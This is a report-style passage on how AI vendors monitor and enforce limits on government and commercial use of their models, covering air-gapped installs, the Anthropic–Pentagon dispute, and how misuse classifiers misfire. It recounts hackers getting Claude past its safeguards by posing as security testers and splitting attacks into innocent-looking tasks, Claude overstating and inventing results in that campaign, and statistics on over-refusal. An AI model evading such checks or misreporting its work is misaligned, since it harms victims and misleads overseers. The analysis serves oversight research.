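Microsoft therefore knows who bought the system and roughly how large it is, but could still misjudge how much AI work the system can do. Microsoft charges by the number of cores in the main processors, while the speed of most AI work depends on graphics chips. Two customers with the same bill could have very different capacities for transcribing calls.

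Microsoft is also less able to stop the service. It could refuse to renew the licence or supply updates, and an agency without updates would slowly accumulate security flaws. But Microsoft cannot switch off a machine it has no connection to, and for disconnected systems the FAQ gives no equivalent of the 30-day limit.

### Google's staff inside the air gap

Google has sold Gemini for air-gapped installations since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that Google surveys the customer's site before installation to check that it has enough space, power and cooling. Google would therefore know the system's location and could estimate how much computing the building could support. Once installed, the system does not need to contact Google.

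But a customer can use Gemini only if Google operates the system. Google Cloud does not license the models to the customer or let it download any part of them. The agency's software would send requests to Gemini through an API on a machine that Google runs. The air gap stops the system from reporting to Google automatically, but people working for Google would still maintain it. They would probably notice how busy the machines were, and they could stop the service if Google told them to. The terms don't specify whether they may look at prompts or what they may report to headquarters.

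Google's arrangement is probably meant more to protect Gemini from theft than to watch customers. The terms require secured rooms, access logs and prompt notice of any security breach. Google can immediately suspend a customer it suspects of trying to copy a model or build a competing service. Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also applies, but the terms do not list surveillance by the customer as a ground for immediate suspension. Google might still be able to suspend a customer for surveillance under its main contract.

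If the service allows it, the agency could also change Gemini's safety filters or switch them off, and would then be solely responsible for the results. The terms do not mention any report to Google about what the filters block.

An earlier version of the terms, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* (2024), gave Google another way to check software that customers ran themselves. Customers had to describe their use in a detailed written report, and Google could audit them against the agreed limits on installation and use. The current terms omit this clause, though they refer to rules in the customer's main contract on verifying reports. An auditor could count installed copies fairly easily, but would need to see the agency's searches and case files to find out whether it was tracking journalists.

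### Running a model on rented chips

The agency could avoid the AI companies' checks without buying a server by renting chips and installing an open-weight model on them. Only the host could then notice misuse, and it can learn little about the work from its billing and machine records.

AWS has limited its own access more than some hosts have. It promises in its service terms that its staff have "no technical means" of reading what customers process on its main type of rented machine, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claim. If the promise holds, AWS could not inspect the agency's running speech model even after a credible accusation, so it would have to question the agency or suspend it.

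A suspended customer could move a model quickly. A model with 120 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 60 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in about eight minutes. Moving a large archive of recordings would take much longer.

A cloud company may monitor the use of an open-weight model less closely, even when it runs the model as a managed service. On Bedrock, AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from its rule on storing flagged requests. Storing those requests would do little to stop a determined abuser, who could download the same models and run them elsewhere.

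### What an open-weight licence can enforce

If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no host or vendor can monitor how it uses the model. The developer's licence may still set conditions, but some licences contain almost none. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows nearly any use. An agency that used R1 to track people would not breach the licence, though it might break the law.

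Meta's licence for its Llama models was stricter. It incorporated a policy that banned military use and espionage, among other things. The licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, and that user then had to delete the model.

Meta can end a licence of this kind, but the files will still work. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to discover the breach, prove that the user's system was built on Llama, and sue in a court with jurisdiction over the user. It could do this fairly easily to a large technology company whose product anyone can examine and whose lawyers will respond to a legal demand. A foreign intelligence service would probably ignore the demand, and Meta might never find out that it was using Llama.

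Meta learned of one apparent breach in 2024 because the people responsible had published a paper about it. In November, Reuters reported on the paper, published in June by six Chinese researchers. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The six had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool meant to gather and process intelligence and help with military decisions. Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was or whether the army used it.

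Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that a single outdated American model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Meta had no account to suspend and could not recall the files. Within days, it announced an exception to its ban on military use that would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Chinese companies have since released some of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese army has less need of Llama.

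The researchers could have kept their work secret by not writing the paper. Academics often publish because their careers depend on it, but a surveillance unit has no such incentive, so the misuse revealed in published papers is probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

Journalists would also have fewer sources. If Unit 8200 had run open-weight models on its own servers, the models' developers, unlike Microsoft, would have had no documents about this use to leak. Reporters would have needed sources inside the unit or at the companies that sold it the hardware.

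### How much does a customer lose by leaving?

A provider has more influence over its customers if its monitored models are much better than the models those customers can run themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

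The real gap may be larger. Using results from 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so secret tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle new work.

The agency would lose very little by using a language model that is a few months old, because such a model can search transcripts well. The larger cost would be buying chips and employing people to keep the system running.

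A customer who wants to hack computer systems has more reason to want the newest model. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Someone suspended by an AI company for trying this with a closed model could have downloaded GLM 5.3 and continued.

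## What can vendors see when governments use AI for secret work?

A government that wants to hide its work from a vendor can still buy the vendor's best service instead of settling for an open-weight model. It can use the contract, its secrecy laws and its own networks to control what the vendor learns. Vendors rarely discuss such arrangements, but leaked documents from Google and court filings by Anthropic describe two of them in some detail.

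### Google's forecast for Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon sell cloud services to the Israeli government. Google wrote a report on the deal's risks in January 2021, three months before the two companies won the contract, and a second report afterwards. Both reports leaked, and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* described them in May 2025.

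Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. It could not restrict which services or information the government, including the defence ministry and the security service Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose legal for them, and Israel had exclusive jurisdiction over the contract. If the agency that searches phone calls were Israeli, and Israeli law allowed its recordings, Google might have had no right to object even if it had found out about them.

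Google was also to set up a Classified Team of its own employees, all Israeli nationals with security clearances. The government would give this team information that its members could not share with the rest of the company. They would train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills for specific threats, which suggests their main job was to protect the system. They might still learn what a project was for, but if they suspected a customer was breaking Google's rules, secrecy could prevent them from telling the managers who enforce those rules.

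Google also expected outside investigators to get little information from it. If a foreign authority asked for data, Google had to notify Israel as early as possible and resist the request. Google noted that doing so could violate foreign court orders.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. A vendor can choose what to sell a customer even if it can't monitor how the customer uses its services. Google does not seem to have followed the advice. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools.

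Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions about what it can see. It instead sent a statement it had already given for another article, which said that it had been "very clear about the Nimbus contract" and that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply. But the Israeli finance ministry confirmed that the project has its own amended terms of use, which are confidential. Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The leaked reports also describe Nimbus as unclassified, and mention a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified work. Google did not say whether it is involved in Natrolite.

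The first report was a forecast, so Google may have seen more or less than it expected. But Google predicted that it would see very little of the work under the unclassified contract, and it would probably see even less of any classified work.

### Two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic built versions for them, called Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the public one. This policy let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

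In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended.

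To enforce its surveillance rule, Anthropic would need to know whose calls an agency is searching. Suppose the agency is now an American military intelligence unit. Searching the calls of foreigners abroad may be work the policy allows, but running the same searches on the calls of millions of Americans would probably break it.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Trump administration calls the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk. Congress created this label so that agencies could exclude suppliers who might sabotage their systems or spy on them. Hegseth applied it in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

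Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the decision. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He called this an "operational veto". Michael said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic denied ever seeking a role in approving operations, and offered to disclaim any veto in the contract.

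Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was the software company Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use. The court documents do not explain how Anthropic heard about Claude's role. If Anthropic's account of the technology is correct, it must have learned this from other people or from the news.

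### How Claude runs on a classified network

Anthropic's lawyers responded to the Pentagon in *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. They wrote that once the Pentagon has installed Claude on a classified system, Anthropic cannot see what the military does with it and has no back door, remote kill switch or other technical way to change Claude's behaviour or switch it off.

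The details come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The judge in the other case summarised his account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the intelligence unit used Claude Gov to search its calls, the model and the searches would go through these steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
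2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security and its behaviour, using prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.
3. The Pentagon approves the model and puts it to use on its own secure systems.
4. An analyst sends a search to the model and gets an answer. Anthropic can't see either.
5. A monitoring program gives the prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic can't see the score, and the program can't block the search or change the answer.
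6. When Anthropic wants to improve Claude, it has to train a new model. The Pentagon tests that one too, and decides whether to install it.

Some Anthropic engineers have security clearances, but only the Pentagon can give them access to a model in use, and it supervises their work. Anthropic therefore has none of the tools it uses to check commercial customers. It cannot read flagged prompts, compare searches over time or suspend an account. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit".

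Anthropic's account of its access is more credible than a vendor's ordinary description of its own product. Anthropic had a strong motive to play down its access, because the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. But the government had an equally strong motive to prove Anthropic wrong, and it controls the computers on which Claude runs. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and it stopped making that argument.

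Anthropic can still influence a model through training before handing it over. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on a sealed network with nobody from the company watching. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model that Anthropic had not adapted for government work. Anthropic and its partners then helped the agency get the access it needed.

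Refusals of this kind would probably not stop the intelligence unit. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might reject, and a search for one name in a set of transcripts looks much the same whether the caller is in Ohio or abroad. The model could recognise mass surveillance only if something in its instructions or the transcripts revealed it. Even if it refused, Anthropic would not find out unless somebody complained.

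### Two courts, two answers

The D.C. Circuit heard the first case on 19 May and did not rule that day. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach". The other two judges were more sympathetic to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas said that, even setting aside the idea of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, and everyone knew it would need a new one within months. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might add new red lines.

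The California court ruled first, on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation Hegseth had made under the narrower of the two laws. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the law applies to covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

By then, the government was instead arguing that Anthropic could hide a harmful change in a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and decides when to install a new one. She added that many technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic.

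The ruling did not affect the designation under the other law. Michael announced after the ruling that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Katsas wrote for the majority that this law does not require a bad motive. He answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

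Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her objection that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern.

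On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Under the majority's reasoning, a vendor can't easily escape the label by giving up access. Anthropic could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's searches, but it still lost because it would train the next model. A vendor would always have some influence of this kind unless it sold a model once and never updated it.

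### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI agreed to provide its technology to the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

OpenAI's public statement about the agreement, from the end of February 2026, described much more access than Anthropic had. OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, and not on equipment in the field, where they might control a weapon directly. It would run its own safety systems with the models, including classifiers that it could update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the military, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI argued that this would let it check for itself whether the military was respecting its limits, including those on domestic mass surveillance and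 autonomous weapons. It also said that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

But OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, a phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons refers to cases where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it might forbid less if the Pentagon changed its policy.

In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which leaked to the press and became part of the California case, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, so his opinion is weak evidence. But it raises a reasonable question about what OpenAI's classifiers can detect. A classifier that reads one search at a time would have the same trouble as Claude in telling an American's phone call from a foreigner's, unless somebody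 gave it that information.

Google's agreement for classified work is known mainly from press reports in April 2026. According to these reports, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google said it provides access to its commercial models through an API, including on its own infrastructure. Google's staff operate Gemini in its commercial air-gapped product, but it is unclear from the reported terms whether they would do so on the Pentagon's networks or what they could see there.

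The table compares the three arrangements. The entries for OpenAI and Google date from early 2026, and neither company has published its full contract.

| | Anthropic, according to its court filings | OpenAI, according to its own statement | Google, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The government's secure systems | Cloud only | Partly on Google's infrastructure |
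| The vendor's automated checks | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Filters that Google adjusts on request |
| The vendor's cleared staff | Access only if the Pentagon grants it | Engineers and safety researchers take part | Not stated |
| If the vendor suspects a breach | It can rely only on its contract | It can end the contract | It has no veto over lawful decisions |

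The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk for its supposed access to a running model, then accepted a company that described having much more access. Contract terms probably explain the difference. Anthropic noted in its brief that government lawyers had told the California court "the challenged actions would not have occurred" if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's wording. The Pentagon seems willing to let a vendor observe how it uses AI, as long as the vendor has agreed in advance to nearly every use it might observe.

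### What can cleared staff observe?

OpenAI's arrangement depends heavily on its cleared employees, who could in principle understand the military's work far better than a classifier can. An engineer who helps the intelligence unit set up its search system would see which recordings it uses and might hear why. Microsoft's engineers learned a good deal about Unit 8200's storage project this way.

Governments normally show even people with a clearance only the secrets they need for a particular task. The intelligence unit could give an OpenAI engineer invented transcripts to use while repairing the search software, without showing them the real ones.

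Cleared staff also have to choose which prompts to review. Suppose the military sends 500,000 prompts a day and a classifier flags one in a thousand. Ten reviewers could check the 500 flagged prompts at 50 each, but they would have no time for the other 499,500. If the classifier does not recognise surveillance, the evidence of it will be among the prompts they don't read.

Reporting a concern is harder than noticing one, because the prompts are secret and an employee can't describe them to a manager who lacks a security clearance, let alone to a journalist. OpenAI could reduce this problem by getting clearances for a senior executive and a lawyer, who could then decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI did not explain in its statement who would make that decision or what they would be allowed to know. Without such a procedure, OpenAI's observers could know things that the company does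 not, as some employees on Google's Classified Team in Israel may.

An employee who suspects a crime could report it to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence or to an inspector general, an official who looks into wrongdoing inside a government department. These offices can handle secret material, but they mostly investigate whether the government has broken the law or wasted money, and a lawful use can still break a vendor's policy.

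### Should the vendor be able to see and intervene?

The Pentagon's best argument is that relying on a vendor that can monitor or block its work is dangerous. If soldiers used a model to translate intercepted calls during an attack, the vendor's classifier could mistake the work for mass surveillance and block the translation, and people could die before anyone at the company responded. A vendor that only monitored use would also create a danger, because anyone who stole its log of the military's prompts would learn the military's targets and plans. The Pentagon can also argue that the public did not elect Anthropic. Congress and the courts set limits on surveillance, and a company that adds its own could add more once the military relies on its product.

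Anthropic's best argument is that it acted as an honest supplier should. It stated its limits before the Pentagon bought the product, which a saboteur would not have done, and the Pentagon accepted them for more than a year. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor, so the military could easily have avoided depending on it. Anthropic was concerned that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. A promise to use Claude lawfully does not address that concern, particularly when the use is secret and the government interprets the law for itself.

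The Pentagon's argument is strong against a vendor that can interrupt an operation, but much weaker against a rule that the vendor can't enforce, and the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. The weakness of such a rule is that Anthropic would have had no technical way to find out if the intelligence unit had used Claude to search the calls of millions of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, but one would expect that whether the military had followed them or ignored them.

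Separating the ability to monitor use from the ability to block it could avoid part of this conflict. Claude Gov's risk scores are already a step in this direction, because the program that records them cannot block anything and the scores never reach Anthropic. The Pentagon could let an inspector general review the scores and tell Anthropic only whether there had been a serious breach. The military would keep its secrets and its freedom to act, and Anthropic would have some basis for believing that its rule was being followed.

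This would work only if the scores measured the right thing, and the court documents do not explain what the scores measure. A program designed to detect requests for weapons designs could give a very low score to an ordinary search for an American's name. Anthropic would also have to trust the inspector general, who works within the Pentagon and whom the president can remove.

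## How reliable is the evidence of misuse that providers gather?

Anthropic and OpenAI can read at least some of what most of their commercial customers send, though Anthropic cannot see any prompts on the Pentagon's networks. Both companies investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of the results in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, fraud and surveillance. In such investigations, a provider can use prompts and metadata, which is more than Microsoft allowed itself to use when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of Azure. The provider still has to work out who the user is, what they want and whether what they wrote is true.

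### A hacking campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers had Claude do most of the work. They told it that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned the hackers' accounts as it found them.

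Some of the evidence was metadata. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. It also fed in far more data than it got back as text, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. A provider could count requests and measure their size even if it stored no prompts, but it would need the content to learn which organisations the hackers were attacking.

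Some of the logged content was wrong, however, because Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who believed everything in the logs would have counted break-ins that never happened. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and does not explain how, though it notified affected organisations, which could have checked their own systems.

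Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not present its evidence for this. It also published no technical traces, such as the hackers' network addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The difference may only be looser wording, but readers can't tell which description is closer to the evidence.

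### Operatives who wrote to their bosses with ChatGPT

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group had tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this group connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Their network addresses would have been a poor guide to who they were.

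NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes operatives who mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about a fake think tank they ran in Latin America. The article does not mention what first made OpenAI suspicious. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives were trying to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught".

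An internal report is unusually good evidence of what somebody intends, but people exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI found that the Russian operatives had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it had to check their claims against outside sources. In one report, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported on one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to coverage of it in Poland. This confirms that the event took place, but NPR cites no evidence that the operatives caused it apart from their own account.

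OpenAI also saw only part of the operation. In most cases it did not see the Russians use its models to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the think tank published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. A classifier that detected only AI-written propaganda would have missed that research.

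The Iranian accounts left more evidence that anyone could check. They used ChatGPT to write and polish articles by seven invented journalists, and small news outlets published almost 100 of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in the Middle East Monitor alone. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to run the campaign, but could not identify the firm.

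Anthropic had a similar problem identifying the client behind a network of about 70 fake news sites. It traced the sites to a French advertising agency, partly because they all used the same web hosting, but could not confirm who had paid the agency.

### When the account belongs to somebody else

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. For a month, the hacker used only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed malicious requests with the customers' own traffic. Anthropic's billing and identity records would therefore have linked the malicious requests to innocent companies. In another case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

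Anthropic does not explain how the French-speaking hacker was detected. When it announced its new monitoring system for businesses, Anthropic said that the use of stolen credentials is hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic and recognise abnormal behaviour. It counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had breached at least 14 of them. It estimated that the hacker stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, which is a wide range for a company that had access to the hacker's conversations. It describes the hacker as a single French speaker and gives no name.

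Careless hackers sometimes reveal more about themselves. One ShinyHunters affiliate used several known aliases and exposed the address of a server. In a separate case, Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates and that one was being interviewed for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic does not explain how it knew, but people often use the same chatbot for work and for job applications.

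Stolen keys make it harder to draw conclusions about any customer, including the agency that searches phone calls. If its provider found somebody using the agency's key to attack a bank, the culprit would more likely be a thief than the agency. But if the provider found searches for journalists, the agency's director could blame a thief for those too. The provider could check whether the searches came from the agency's usual network addresses and at its usual hours. It could also ask when the agency noticed the theft and whether it cancelled the key.

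### Evidence from outside

Anthropic found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, was using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station and to keep records on opposition politicians. Most of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. In the review that followed the tip, Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation that had belonged to Wagner and is now thought to be controlled by Russian foreign intelligence.

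As in Microsoft's case, outside investigators told Anthropic where to look. The same investigators also confirmed the identities of the people involved. This confirmation is less independent than Anthropic presents it to be, because if the investigators had named the wrong person at the start, they would probably have made the same mistake again.

A case involving Russian hackers has better support. Anthropic found a group spying on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, partly through hotel wifi. Microsoft had reported the same hotel method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic also notes that its attribution matches public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Two companies with different records are less likely to both be wrong than one company alone, though Anthropic may have relied on the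 earlier reports to identify the hackers.

### Why most alarms are false

Investigators spend time on a case only after something has singled it out, and with automated systems most of what gets singled out is innocent. The reason is that misuse is rare. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

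true alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are correct = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

The classifier flags only one innocent request in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. If the provider suspended a customer after every alarm, about 111 suspensions would result from innocent requests for every one that resulted from misuse.

If the provider then reviews every alarm a second time, and this review keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are correct. That is much better, but the provider would still be wrong more often than right if it treated every remaining alarm as proof. It would also have missed 14 or 15 of the 100 malicious requests.

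The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. In the table, only the number of malicious requests changes, while the classifier and the review stay the same.

| Malicious requests per 10 million | Correct alarms after the classifier | Correct alarms after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 90% |

A provider does not know which row applies to it, because it does not know how much misuse it has missed. It can find out how many of its alarms are correct only by investigating a sample of them.

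The second review can clear 99% of the false alarms only if it has information that the classifier lacked. A reviewer who reads only the same prompt will tend to make the same mistake. A request for weaknesses in a company's server reads the same whether the company has hired the user to test its defences or the user plans to steal from it. The reviewer would need to know what the user asked earlier, what kind of business the customer runs and whether the server's owner had agreed. Some of this may be in earlier prompts, if the provider or the customer keeps them. The rest may exist only in the customer's files, such as the court order that would explain why one of the agency's analysts was searching for a lawyer.

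The review also has to take little staff time. If one person can check 50 alarms a day, the provider would need 200 people to check 10,000 a day. This is why Microsoft, for example, usually has another AI model check flagged prompts and turns to people only when that fails.

Providers can reduce the problem by counting flags per account. Suppose hackers send 5,000 requests from one account, disguised so well that the classifier flags only 1 in 100. The account still collects 50 flags, while an ordinary customer who sent as many requests would collect about five at the false-alarm rate above. Something like this probably happened in the 2025 espionage case, where each task looked legitimate but the activity as a whole did not.

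But this calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly among innocent customers, and they are not. A security firm that tests its clients' defences asks about break-ins all day and could easily collect 50 flags too. The hackers in the espionage case claimed to work for this kind of firm.

### Published error rates

Companies publish few error rates for the systems they run, and the figures they do publish measure different things. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that use jailbreaks to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only refusals by the model itself. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and later checks, which may catch an attacker who gets past the model. OpenAI counted only requests it wanted the model to refuse, so the 91.5% figure does not show how often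 Astra refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the whole system.

Anthropic published both kinds of figure for a set of classifiers in early 2025. In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, they raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals per 10 million requests. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of about 0.05% for a newer version, or 5,000 refusals per 10 million requests. These classifiers look mainly for questions about dangerous weapons, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a provider would recognise surveillance.

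A company can measure false alarms on real traffic by reading a sample of flagged requests. Measuring how many malicious requests get through is much harder. If 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Companies therefore test their systems on attacks they wrote themselves or paid others to invent, but real attackers may behave differently.

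A provider also has to decide how readily its classifier flags requests. A more sensitive classifier misses less misuse but wrongly flags more innocent people. For biological weapons, OpenAI wants to miss almost nothing. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that 99% accuracy, or even one error in 100,000, would not be enough. A classifier this sensitive would stop a lot of lawful work if it enforced a rule against tracking people, because ordinary police searches look much like forbidden ones.

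### The customers who get blocked

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If the system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may let the user review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

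A whole organisation can lose access to a model if its requests are repeatedly flagged. OpenAI says in its guide to the safety checks introduced with GPT-5 that it sorts requests by risk and emails a warning to organisations whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If these requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI also treats some accounts as higher risk. For these, Astra refuses a broader range of requests about hacking, and the monitoring systems take more context into account. This makes sense for repeat attackers, but if OpenAI puts an innocent security researcher in this group, the researcher will get more refusals, and closer monitoring may find more requests that look suspicious. These extra refusals and detections would not be independent evidence of misuse, because they would result from the original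 mistake.

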